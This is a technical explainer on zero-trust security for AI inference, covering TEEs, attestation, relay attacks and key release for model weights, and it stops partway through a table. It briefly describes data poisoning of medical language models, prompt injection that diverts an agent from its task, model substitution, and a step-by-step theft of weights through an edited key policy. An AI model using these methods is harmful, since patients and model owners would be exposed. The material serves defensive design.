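# Zero-trust design for AI infrastructure: what to check when the servers, the application code or the model may be compromised

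## What zero trust means and whom an AI deployment has to trust

Zero trust is the computer security principle that no user, machine or program gets access to anything merely because of where it sits on a network or who owns it. Every access depends on a current check. The idea is older than the name. The US Defense Department published a scheme called "black core", which moved protection from the edge of the network to the individual transaction, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised the case against relying on one static defence around a large network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US standards institute NIST published as Special Publication 800-207. Newer guidance still builds on it, including NIST's *Implementing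 a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide developed with 24 collaborators.

In AI deployments, the principle applies to more than network access. Anyone who sends data to an AI model depends on the servers, the software around the model and the model itself, and an attacker may have compromised any of them.

### The guarded network

The older design puts a firewall around an organisation's network and trusts whatever is inside. A user who logs in at the edge can then reach many systems with few further checks. Firewalls block attacks from the internet, but they are much less useful against someone already inside, and they don't protect staff working from home or data in a rented cloud. Rose and colleagues name "lateral movement", in which an intruder moves from one internal system to the next, as one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

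An example from health care is the attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments. Witty (2024), chief executive of the parent company, described the attack to the Senate Finance Committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*. On February 12, 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote desktop portal that did not have multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough. They moved laterally, copied data out and, nine days after entering, released ransomware that encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. The files at risk could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America", and by late April the parent company had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health providers whose payments had stopped.

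A second login factor might well have kept these criminals out, so weak login security was partly to blame. But one weak login should not give an attacker access to so much of the system.

### What NIST put in its place

Zero trust starts from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network, and that the organisation's own network deserves no more confidence than anyone else's. Rose and colleagues turn this into seven tenets. In plain words:

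1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, and a request from inside the office must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs. Entry to one system does not carry over to another.
4. The decision depends on who is asking and on the state of their software and device. It may also depend on time, place and recent behaviour.
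5. The organisation monitors its machines, and may refuse all connections from one that has a known weakness or that an attacker has subverted.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its machines, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

These tenets are ideals, and Rose and colleagues concede that an organisation may not fully meet all of them. The tenets apply only to work within an organisation or with its partners, because a company cannot impose its internal rules on the public.

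Two components put the tenets into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, refusing or cutting off access. Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the personnel database. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. These two parts make up the decision point. The engine looks up the employee's account and privileges, compares the laptop's software and patches with the organisation's records, and checks the database's access requirements and reports of current attacks. Some engines require a request to meet every criterion, while others compute a weighted score and compare it with a threshold.

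If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a channel between the program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The laptop program and the gateway together form the enforcement point. Encrypted data flows between them until the work is done or the administrator ends the session because of a time-out, a failed re-check or a security alert. Control messages travel separately from the data, on a network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly.

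An engine that takes earlier requests into account can detect more suspicious activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly requests more than 100. Each request is within the officer's role, so an engine that checks each one separately may not detect the change.

Even zero trust designs rely on some trust. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind the enforcement point to an airport terminal. Passengers and crew mix freely once past the security check, and all of them are trusted to the level of that check. They advise making this area as small as possible by moving the enforcement point close to the resource. Organisations also have more enforcement points than their plans show. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni points out that rented online applications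 apply their own access rules, and that attackers have bypassed zero trust designs that left these rules out.

In the laptop example, the organisation owns the database and doubts the person asking for access. Someone who sends confidential data to another company's AI model is in the reverse position, because they are making the request and have reason to doubt the system that receives it.

### The hospital, the vendor and the operator

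A hospital might want an AI model to summarise patient records. A vendor owns the model and keeps it secret to protect its business. Another company, the operator, owns the servers.

The vendor mainly guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it. An inference server is a machine that holds the weights and computes the answers. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The patient record goes in as a long sequence of tokens, and the summary comes out one token at a time.

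Defences of such a system often use three cryptographic tools. An encryption key is a secret value that makes encrypted data readable again. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

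Encryption protects the record on its way to the server and the weights on disk. It stops helping when the computation starts, because the server needs both in readable form to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judges it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the moment of decryption as a "critical exposure window". During that window, the hospital's records and the vendor's main asset, the weights, are both readable in the memory of a machine that neither of them owns.

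Each of the three parties is at risk from the other two. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls this a three-way trust dilemma. Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) design for the same situation in *Tyche* and call it "full mutual distrust".

| Party | Fears from the hospital | Fears from the vendor | Fears from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (data owner) | – | Misuse or leaking of patient records by the model or its software | Reading of records while the server works on them |
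| Vendor (model owner) | Extraction of the weights | – | Copying of the weights from memory or storage |
| Operator (infrastructure) | Malicious code in the jobs it submits | Malicious code that breaks out and takes over the server | – |

The operator runs programs that it did not write and may be unable to inspect, alongside those of other customers. It also has a commercial interest in being unable to see what it hosts, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect it to assure the other two parties that it can't.

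The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for a security guarantee to hold. Under ordinary hosting, the hospital's trusted computing base for keeping its records confidential includes the operator's hardware, system software and staff, and the vendor's code. Zero-trust design tries to shorten that list and to provide evidence for trusting whatever remains on it.

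### A compromised host

The host is the physical server together with its firmware, operating system, administrators and hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones. An attacker who controls the host can read and alter anything in ordinary memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell designers to assume that the attacker has complete control of every machine, storage bucket and network connection, except for the inside of a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the host cannot read or alter its memory.

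All of this can happen under an honest operator, through a break-in or one dishonest employee. In the hospital's case, an administrator could copy the server's memory on a busy morning and take the records of every patient whose file the model was reading, as well as the vendor's weights.

The attacker can also lie about what the server is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's isolation technology, describes three ways: run the customer's program unencrypted while claiming it is encrypted, change the code before loading it, or start a different program that impersonates it. A distant customer cannot tell any of these from a correct deployment without remote attestation, which is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what it has measured.

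### Compromised application code

A lot of ordinary software sits between the hospital and the model's weights. It routes requests, splits text into tokens, loads the model and writes logs. Much of this code has to handle the records in readable form to work, so an attacker who controls it can make it send them elsewhere without breaking into the host.

This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests on to many model providers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that on March 24 two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and stayed up for about 40 minutes. The project then tightened its release process, but on October 21 its release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, which steals credentials and loads tools for running an attacker's commands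 remotely. If the hospital's records had passed through a gateway with that version installed, the attackers could have taken the gateway's access keys and used them, or read the records as they passed through.

The signature on the October release gave no protection, because the project's own pipeline had made it. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless.

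Code can also leak secrets without an attacker. In a March 18, 2026 incident report, LiteLLM described a fault that could write access keys in plain text into logs and monitoring records, where anyone with access to those systems could read them.

### A compromised model

Even if the host and application code are sound, someone may have tampered with the model's training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (one in 100,000) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. The hospital's model could therefore pass its acceptance tests and still produce a summary with a false statement about a drug.

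The hospital may also get answers from a model other than the one it tested. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding assistants, calls this model substitution. The provider, a company that resells access or a compromised router in between can switch the model, and the customer can't see the weights or the internal routing. If a cheaper model is answering, the hospital can learn little about it from tests of the approved one. The hospital lacks assurance of model identity, which is the fact that a given set of weights and settings, and no other, produced the answer.

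Finally, even a sound model can follow instructions that someone has hidden in its input, for example in a scanned referral letter. This matters most when the model works as an agent that can open files or start other programs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points to a gap in existing zero trust systems, which check who is requesting access and in what context. An agent with valid credentials can leave its assigned task after reading hostile text, and the policy decision point may then allow the wrong action even though all the information it checked was accurate.

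One participant in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), whose systems process the personal data of millions of citizens, treats the model as untrusted and relies on the architecture around it. Another wants separate teams to develop and train the component that writes answers and the one that checks them, for the same reason that programmers should not test their own code.

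### Where a good check is worthless

Suppose the hospital requires proof only about the host. Remote attestation compares a hash of the loaded software with an approved value. If the vendor had approved LiteLLM's October release before anyone noticed the malware, the hashes would match, and the malicious code would pass attestation and run inside the protected area (the TEE). NVIDIA says its design does not cover application vulnerabilities. It also does not cover availability, since an operator can always refuse to run a job. Ghosn and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that everything inside a TEE is trusted, even though users have to reveal their prompts to model-serving software there that may leak them.

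Code review is not enough on its own. The hospital's experts could read every line of the gateway's code and find nothing wrong, but a compromised host could then run different code. Their review is only as useful as the evidence that the host is running the code they reviewed, and that evidence has to come from the host's hardware. Code review therefore depends on a host check, although a host check can pass even if nobody has reviewed the code.

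Neither protects against poisoned weights. A hash of the weights file can confirm that the server loaded exactly what the vendor released, but if the misinformation was introduced during training, that file was already poisoned. Testing the model's medical answers more thoroughly might reveal the errors, but it wouldn't stop the administrator from copying the server's memory.

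## How a server proves what hardware and software it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) stops that administrator by keeping the server's memory encrypted. But the hospital can't see the server, so it also needs evidence that the TEE is real and that the right software started inside it.

### How a TEE protects memory

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine (VM). When the VM starts, a small separate processor on the CPU chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for that VM alone. It loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit between the chip and the memory modules, which encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts it on return. Data inside the chip stays unencrypted because encrypting the processor's fast internal memory would be too slow, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. The hypervisor never holds the key, so an administrator who copies the server's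 memory gets only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't prevent tampering. A hostile hypervisor could save the encrypted contents of a memory page, wait for the hospital's software to update it, and put the old contents back. The software might then read an outdated allergy list, even though the attacker never decrypted anything. Earlier generations of AMD's SEV had no defence against this. SEV-SNP adds a table that records, for every page of physical memory, which VM owns it, the address where it should appear and whether the VM has accepted it. The hypervisor cannot write to a VM's page without first reassigning it in the table, and the hardware then clears the "accepted" mark. The VM's next read causes a fault, and the VM should shut down.

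One weakness was that the same data written to the same address always gave the same encrypted result, so a hypervisor that watched for repeats could infer something about the data. Newer AMD chips can hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor.

Intel's older design, SGX, protects only part of a program, called an enclave. The trusted computing base is small because it excludes the operating system, but developers usually have to adapt their program, and the enclave still depends on the untrusted operating system for files and network connections. Intel's newer design, TDX, protects a whole VM, as SEV-SNP does. Existing AI software then runs with few changes, but the trusted computing base includes the VM's entire operating system. A hospital that needs NVIDIA's protected GPUs must use a VM-level TEE, because these GPUs don't work with any other kind.

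Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are also VMs. A customer splits one off from a rented server, and it has no permanent storage or outside network connection. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the separation, which protects the data from the customer's staff and software. AMD and Intel treat the hypervisor as hostile, but a Nitro customer has to trust it, so if Amazon is the operator, the hospital still has to trust Amazon.

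### Measured boot

A TEE protects a malicious program just as well as a legitimate one, so the hospital needs a record of what software started inside it. In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device with three layers: start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and the kernel (the core of the operating system). The start-up code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel.

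The measurements go into a register that software cannot simply overwrite. It can only extend the register:

new register = hash(old register, new measurement)

The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes the operation as joining the register's old value and the new hash end to end, then hashing the result. Suppose the register starts at zero, the approved bootloader has measurement B and the approved kernel has measurement K.

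1. The start-up code measures the bootloader. The register becomes R1 = hash(0, B).
2. The bootloader measures the kernel. The register becomes R2 = hash(R1, K).

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader with one whose measurement is B\*. The start-up code measures it before it runs, so the register holds R1\* = hash(0, B\*). Once running, the malicious bootloader can enter any false measurement X for the kernel. To hide itself, it needs an X for which hash(R1\*, X) equals R2. That would mean finding a second input with the same hash as (R1, K), which is infeasible. It can't erase the first entry either. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* notes that extending is a one-way calculation, so nobody can remove a measurement. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the start-up code then measures the malicious bootloader again.

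If an attacker could change the start-up code, every later measurement would be unreliable, so manufacturers make that code very hard to modify.

The final register value is a single number, so it doesn't show which component changed. The machine therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements, which a verifier checks against the register, as the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes. The verifier recalculates the final value from the log, and a forged entry makes the result differ from the register.

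SEV-SNP builds a similar chain as it loads the VM. For each page, the Secure Processor hashes the previous result together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions. Changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value, called the "launch digest". The digest typically covers the VM's firmware, kernel, start-up files, kernel settings and initial processor state. It doesn't cover disks that the VM opens later or code that it downloads. A model's weights usually load from disk after boot, so the digest is evidence about them only if the measured software checks them.

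### From challenge to result

*RFC 9334* describes RATS, an architecture for remote attestation that gives each party a role. The server is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the hospital is the relying party, which acts on the verdict. AMD is an endorser because it vouches for the chip's signing key. The model vendor can be the reference value provider because it knows what the approved software should look like.

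One organisation can hold several roles. For example, the hospital could run its own verifier. If the operator ran the verifier, the hospital would again be trusting the operator's word.

On an AMD server, attestation goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software in the VM passes the nonce to the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel. The Secure Processor puts together a report of about one kilobyte with the nonce, the launch digest, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on.
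3. The Secure Processor signs the report. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture and from the firmware versions, so a different chip or different firmware gives a different key.
4. The verifier checks the certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for the processor family, and that key signs the certificate for this chip. The verifier needs to know only AMD's root key in advance.
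5. The verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the launch digest with the reference values. It also applies its own rules, such as refusing old firmware or a VM with debugging on.
6. The verifier issues a result, and the hospital decides whether to send the records.

The policy decision point of a zero trust system can use the result as an input. A vendor can use the same procedure to decide whether to give a machine the key that decrypts the model's weights.

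Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get the verifier's result to a customer. In the "passport" model, the server obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each customer. In the "background check" model, the customer receives the server's evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result. The passport model saves work when a server has many customers, but a customer may be relying on an old result.

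A fresh nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the challenge, but the measurements in the report may be much older. If a VM has been running for three months, its launch digest describes how it started three months ago.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

The hospital would normally connect to the server using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS confirms the server's network name. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) notes that TLS gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind that name. The hospital therefore needs one proof of the server's name and another of its software and hardware, and an attacker may be able to supply the two from different machines.

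In the simplest attack, a replay, the attacker runs the approved software once, saves the signed report, then installs altered software and presents the saved report. The nonce prevents this because an old report contains the wrong number.

A nonce does not prevent a relay attack, in which the attacker's server forwards the hospital's challenge to an uncompromised server elsewhere. That server returns a genuine, fresh report, which the attacker passes on to the hospital. The signature, certificates, nonce and launch digest are all correct, but the hospital is connected to the attacker's server and sends the patient records there.

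The usual defence uses a 64-byte field in the AMD report that the VM can fill with any data. The VM generates a TLS key pair, keeps the private key inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The hospital checks that this hash matches the public key used on its own connection. An attacker can still relay the report, but can't complete a connection under that key without the private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a nonce, from robust designs, where a relay works only if a private key leaks.

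Sardar (2026) examined systems that exchange attestation evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening messages that set up a connection, and found relay attacks on Meta's AI service, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI. The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system extensively. In another talk, Sardar (2026) traced the problem to binding evidence to a server that the client has not yet authenticated. Meta's design also took its nonce from TLS instead of sending a separate attestation challenge, so the client could not verify that the evidence was fresh.

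An individual draft published in 2026 through the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists 14 vulnerability records for attestation during the handshake, three of them critical. According to the draft, only a secret shared by both ends of the connection can prevent relay attacks. Sardar recommends exchanging attestation evidence after the handshake.

Some proposals still use public handshake data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a hash to bind the evidence to the one-time public value that the server generates for each connection. The client computes the same hash from its own connection, so evidence made for another connection fails the check. This works only if measured software inside the VM can establish that the value came from that VM. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead checks that two components are on the same machine. Each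 component derives a key from its TEE. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ, and a nonce encrypted with one cannot be decrypted with the other.

The IETF has not settled the question. For now, attestation after the handshake looks like the more cautious choice for the hospital, because the published flaws are in the alternative.

### Adding the GPU

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The weights and patient records have to be readable there, so protecting the CPU alone is not enough. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 chip but published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, MLSys 2026).

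The PCIe link between the CPU and GPU is exposed to the host. When the GPU starts, it agrees on a master secret with the NVIDIA driver inside the VM, and the two derive 44 keys from it for different purposes and directions. To send data, software in the VM encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory, which it blocks the host from accessing. A counter changes with every message, so resending an old message fails.

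The GPU produces its own signed report. The key that signs it traces back to a secret fused into the chip, and a chain of five certificates links the key to NVIDIA. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The hospital therefore has to trust NVIDIA as well as AMD or Intel.

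The CPU and GPU reports can show that the hospital's records are protected only if both come from the same machine. An attacker could run the hospital's VM on a genuine AMD server with an unprotected GPU, then submit a GPU report from another machine where confidential mode is on. Both signatures would be valid, but the attacker could read the records in the unprotected GPU's memory.

RATS treats a CPU and GPU as a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, gives the CPU this role. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU report in the free field of Intel's CPU report, so that one signature covers both. If the field is too small, the VM can insert a hash of a document that includes the GPU report, the nonce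 and the TLS key. The CPU's signature doesn't by itself prove that the GPU is attached, so the hospital also relies on the measured software in the VM to have collected the report from the GPU that the VM actually uses.

Models too large for one GPU run on several, which exchange data over separate links called NVLink. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap those links might read or alter data in transit. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between GPUs.

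The CPU and GPU makers also plan to remove the staging buffer by giving an attested GPU direct access to the VM's private memory. Intel and AMD have specified this, but according to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA did not yet support it in June 2026.

### What the IBM study could not inspect

Gu and colleagues found six routes for data between the CPU and GPU and checked each for leaks. On the route that carries management commands, NVIDIA encrypts the commands but leaves most of the surrounding queue information readable. A hostile host could use this information to follow the GPU's activity. The host could also alter the queue's position markers, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

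Other leaks were smaller. Large transfers on a second management route took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The GPU also sends an unprotected signal when it finishes erasing freed memory, which the host could tamper with.

They also scanned all 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not judge whether leaving them visible is safe.

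The largest gap is in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on its GPUs. Weights and user data pass through CUDA, and much of its code is closed. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetch encryption keys but had to infer how it uses them, so they marked the security of this route as unknown. They didn't find patient records leaking there, but the hospital has to trust NVIDIA that none do. The tests also used one H100 at a time, so they didn't cover traffic between GPUs. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

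### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz took earlier measurements on the H100 (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025).

| Workload | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
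| Answering, with patched software | 1 B200 | About 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| Answering, with standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Answering, 229-billion-weight model, 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| Same model and answer length | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Same model, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | About 14% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Answering (Chrapek and colleagues) | H100 | 4–8% |

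Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since the GPU computes at almost full speed. Each job that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In a synthetic test with about 181 jobs per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the jobs into one submission, this ratio fell to 1.04.

The 34–39% loss comes instead from how the serving software copies each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but confidential mode forces it to wait. A software patch removes most of the delay.

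Encrypting traffic between GPUs cuts the speed of their group exchanges by about 10%, and no patch removes this slowdown. It matters most while the model reads its input, so tasks with long prompts and short answers, such as the hospital's summaries, slow down most. In tests with 256-token answers and some optimisations off, the performance loss on four GPUs rose from 9% with 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. A different model, set up so that the GPUs did not share the work of relating tokens to one another, lost only about 2% at 32,000. The hospital's operator should therefore measure the loss on its own workload rather than rely on a headline figure.

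Loading a model is also slower with protection on. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those rates, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. The delay matters mainly for servers that often switch models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues that also found faster model swapping without protection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes.

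### What a valid attestation establishes

If every check passes, the hospital knows that a chip with an AMD-certified key signed the report after the challenge, and that the VM started from the approved image, on acceptable firmware and with debugging off. If the evidence is properly bound, the hospital also knows that its connection ends inside that VM, and that the VM's software received a report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

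Attestation does not show that the approved software is safe. The launch digest also stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running VM, so a new attestation would look just like the first.

The report also doesn't show who physically holds the machine. AMD's design protects against a hostile hypervisor run by the operator, but it assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't attack the chip or its memory connections. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind, including TEE.fail. A genuine chip in an attacker's workshop can produce the same valid report as one in a guarded data centre. Some reports identify the individual chip, but AMD also offers cloud providers a signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. *TEE Anchor* therefore proposes a separate proof that the machine belongs to an organisation the customer trusts, which means the hospital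 has to rely on the operator again.

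## Releasing the model's decryption key only to a verified machine

Attestation only produces a report. The hospital can refuse to send records to a server that fails the check, but the vendor's weights may already be on the operator's disks, and a failed check would not stop anyone from running them. The vendor therefore encrypts the weights before shipping them and releases the key to a server only after that server passes attestation. Other machines can hold a copy of the file but cannot decrypt it without the key.

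Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the commercial motive for restricting the key. A developer that has spent millions of dollars training a model may want to license it to a customer who will run it on their own servers. If the developer hands over readable weights, the customer can copy them and no longer needs the developer.

### From request to decryption

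NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this kind of key release. Version 1.0.0 came out in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The architecture uses Kubernetes, a common system for distributing programs across many servers, and runs each workload in its own small confidential VM.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor first signs its serving software, encrypts the weights and writes a release policy. The supplier of the confidential computing software and the operator then register the reference values. The vendor should have the final say over these values, because anyone who can add one can get their own software approved.

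After that, as NVIDIA describes it, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The vendor's software starts inside the VM with access only to the encrypted weights. A program beside it, the Attestation Agent, contacts the Key Broker Service, which runs outside the VM, and gets a fresh nonce.
2. The agent collects signed evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to the Attestation Service.
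4. The Attestation Service compares the evidence with the reference values. It can pass the GPU's part to a service that NVIDIA runs.
5. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token that records the result.
6. The agent presents the token and asks for one particular key. The broker fetches that key from a key management system and sends it into the VM over a secure channel.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting requests.

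In NIST's terms, the Attestation Service and the release policy form the policy decision point. The Key Broker Service is the policy enforcement point, because it releases or withholds the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation* notes that the default is to refuse any client without valid evidence from a TEE. Encryption also makes this enforcement point harder to bypass than an ordinary gateway in front of a database, because an intruder who gets around the broker and takes the weights file still can't read it.

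### What the release rule has to cover

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) writes the rule as four conditions that must all hold:

release = evidence valid AND platform allowed AND application allowed AND binding matches

"Evidence valid" means the signatures are valid. "Platform allowed" covers the chip and its firmware, and "application allowed" covers the software and the job it is doing. "Binding matches" means the evidence belongs to this connection. The hash in the report's free field covers the nonce, the TLS key and the role of the party asking, so evidence made for the hospital's session can't be used to get the vendor's key.

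The application condition is easy to get wrong. Confidential AI uses a version of Kubernetes, described in *C8s*, that runs many programs in one confidential VM. The launch digest doesn't cover these programs, so they all have the same attestation. If key release depended only on the digest, any program on an approved machine could fetch any other program's secrets. Confidential AI therefore gave each workload its own identity. A program gets no key if its image or start-up settings differ from the approved ones. *C8s* also requires a policy for each key, which allows its release only to a given combination of machine measurement and workload.

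The hospital can protect its records in the same way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a client that encrypts its data with a key that the key service will use only for an approved TEE. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the server receives the vendor's key only after both the vendor and the user have verified the server.

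### Envelope encryption

A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, far too much to send through a key service. Vendors therefore commonly use envelope encryption. One key, the data encryption key, encrypts the weights. A second, the key encryption key, stays in the key service and encrypts, or "wraps", the first. The vendor can store the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights, since neither is readable without the key service.

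In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key. It sends the key service the wrapped data key and an attestation document that contains the public key. The key service verifies the document, unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Programs on the untrusted host relay these messages, but only the TEE can decrypt the returned data key.

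The key encryption key never leaves the key service, so a thief can't copy it from a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decrypting the weights then requires authorisation under the key service's policy instead of knowledge of the key. A thief who gets that authorisation doesn't need to copy the key, so the security of the weights depends on who controls the service.

### Where the key service runs

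The open-source components in NVIDIA's release don't include the key vault, and in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, an external key management system is the operator's choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key management system.

| Location of the key service | Who could still decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the vendor's account | The vendor, the cloud provider, and anyone who can edit the key policy | Little to build, but two more parties to trust |
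| A machine that the vendor owns | The vendor, and anyone who breaks into that machine or fools its attestation check | The vendor must build a secure service and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Only someone who breaks the TEE or exploits the approved software | Many TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient because it may already support rules based on attestation. But the provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass those rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the same objection to any key service that only software rules protect if someone other than the vendor controls it.

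The objection may apply to one of NVIDIA's own designs. In the version of *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for whole virtual machines, the vendor places its keys and release policy in a key service on the premises. If the operator administers that service, the vendor is trusting the operator again. Hardware that resists key extraction would help, but someone still has to administer its policy.

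Running the key service on the vendor's own machine removes the cloud provider from the decision to release the key. The vendor then has to validate attestation documents itself, and a mistake could be as damaging as a stolen key. If the service fails to check a signature properly, an attacker can replace the approved software with a malicious version and still receive the key.

In *C8s*, a broker checks the release conditions, then forwards the request to a deposit service that the secret's owner runs. The owner also receives the server's attestation report, so it doesn't have to rely on the broker's check.

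When the key service runs inside the TEE, the key is created there and never leaves. But if the TEE has no permanent storage, the service must run continuously and hold the key in encrypted memory. A restart would then destroy the key, and the vendor would have to encrypt the weights again from another copy, which thieves could also target.

### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic work through an attack on the cloud provider's key service. Suppose the vendor uses Amazon's cloud and its policy allows decryption only for requests from an approved TEE. An attacker steals the login of the vendor's cloud administrator and does the following:

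1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and copies them.
2. The attacker looks up which key in Amazon's key service protects them.
3. The attacker edits that key's policy to give their own account permission to decrypt.
4. The attacker asks the key service to decrypt, and reads the weights.

The TEE and the attestation check both work correctly throughout the attack. The attacker doesn't need to forge evidence because the edited policy no longer requires any. Anyone allowed to edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights, so the vendor should restrict permission to edit it as tightly as permission to decrypt them.

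If the vendor runs the key service on its own machine, the cloud administrator no longer controls the policy, which closes this route. Logging every decryption helps the vendor discover a theft, though perhaps only after it has happened. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. A server that runs for months between restarts needs the service for only a few minutes. But the protection is weak if the stolen account can also bring the service back online.

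### RAND's security levels

How much of this protection a vendor needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. The US research organisation RAND defines five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each corresponding to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | The system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who attack opportunistically |
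| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
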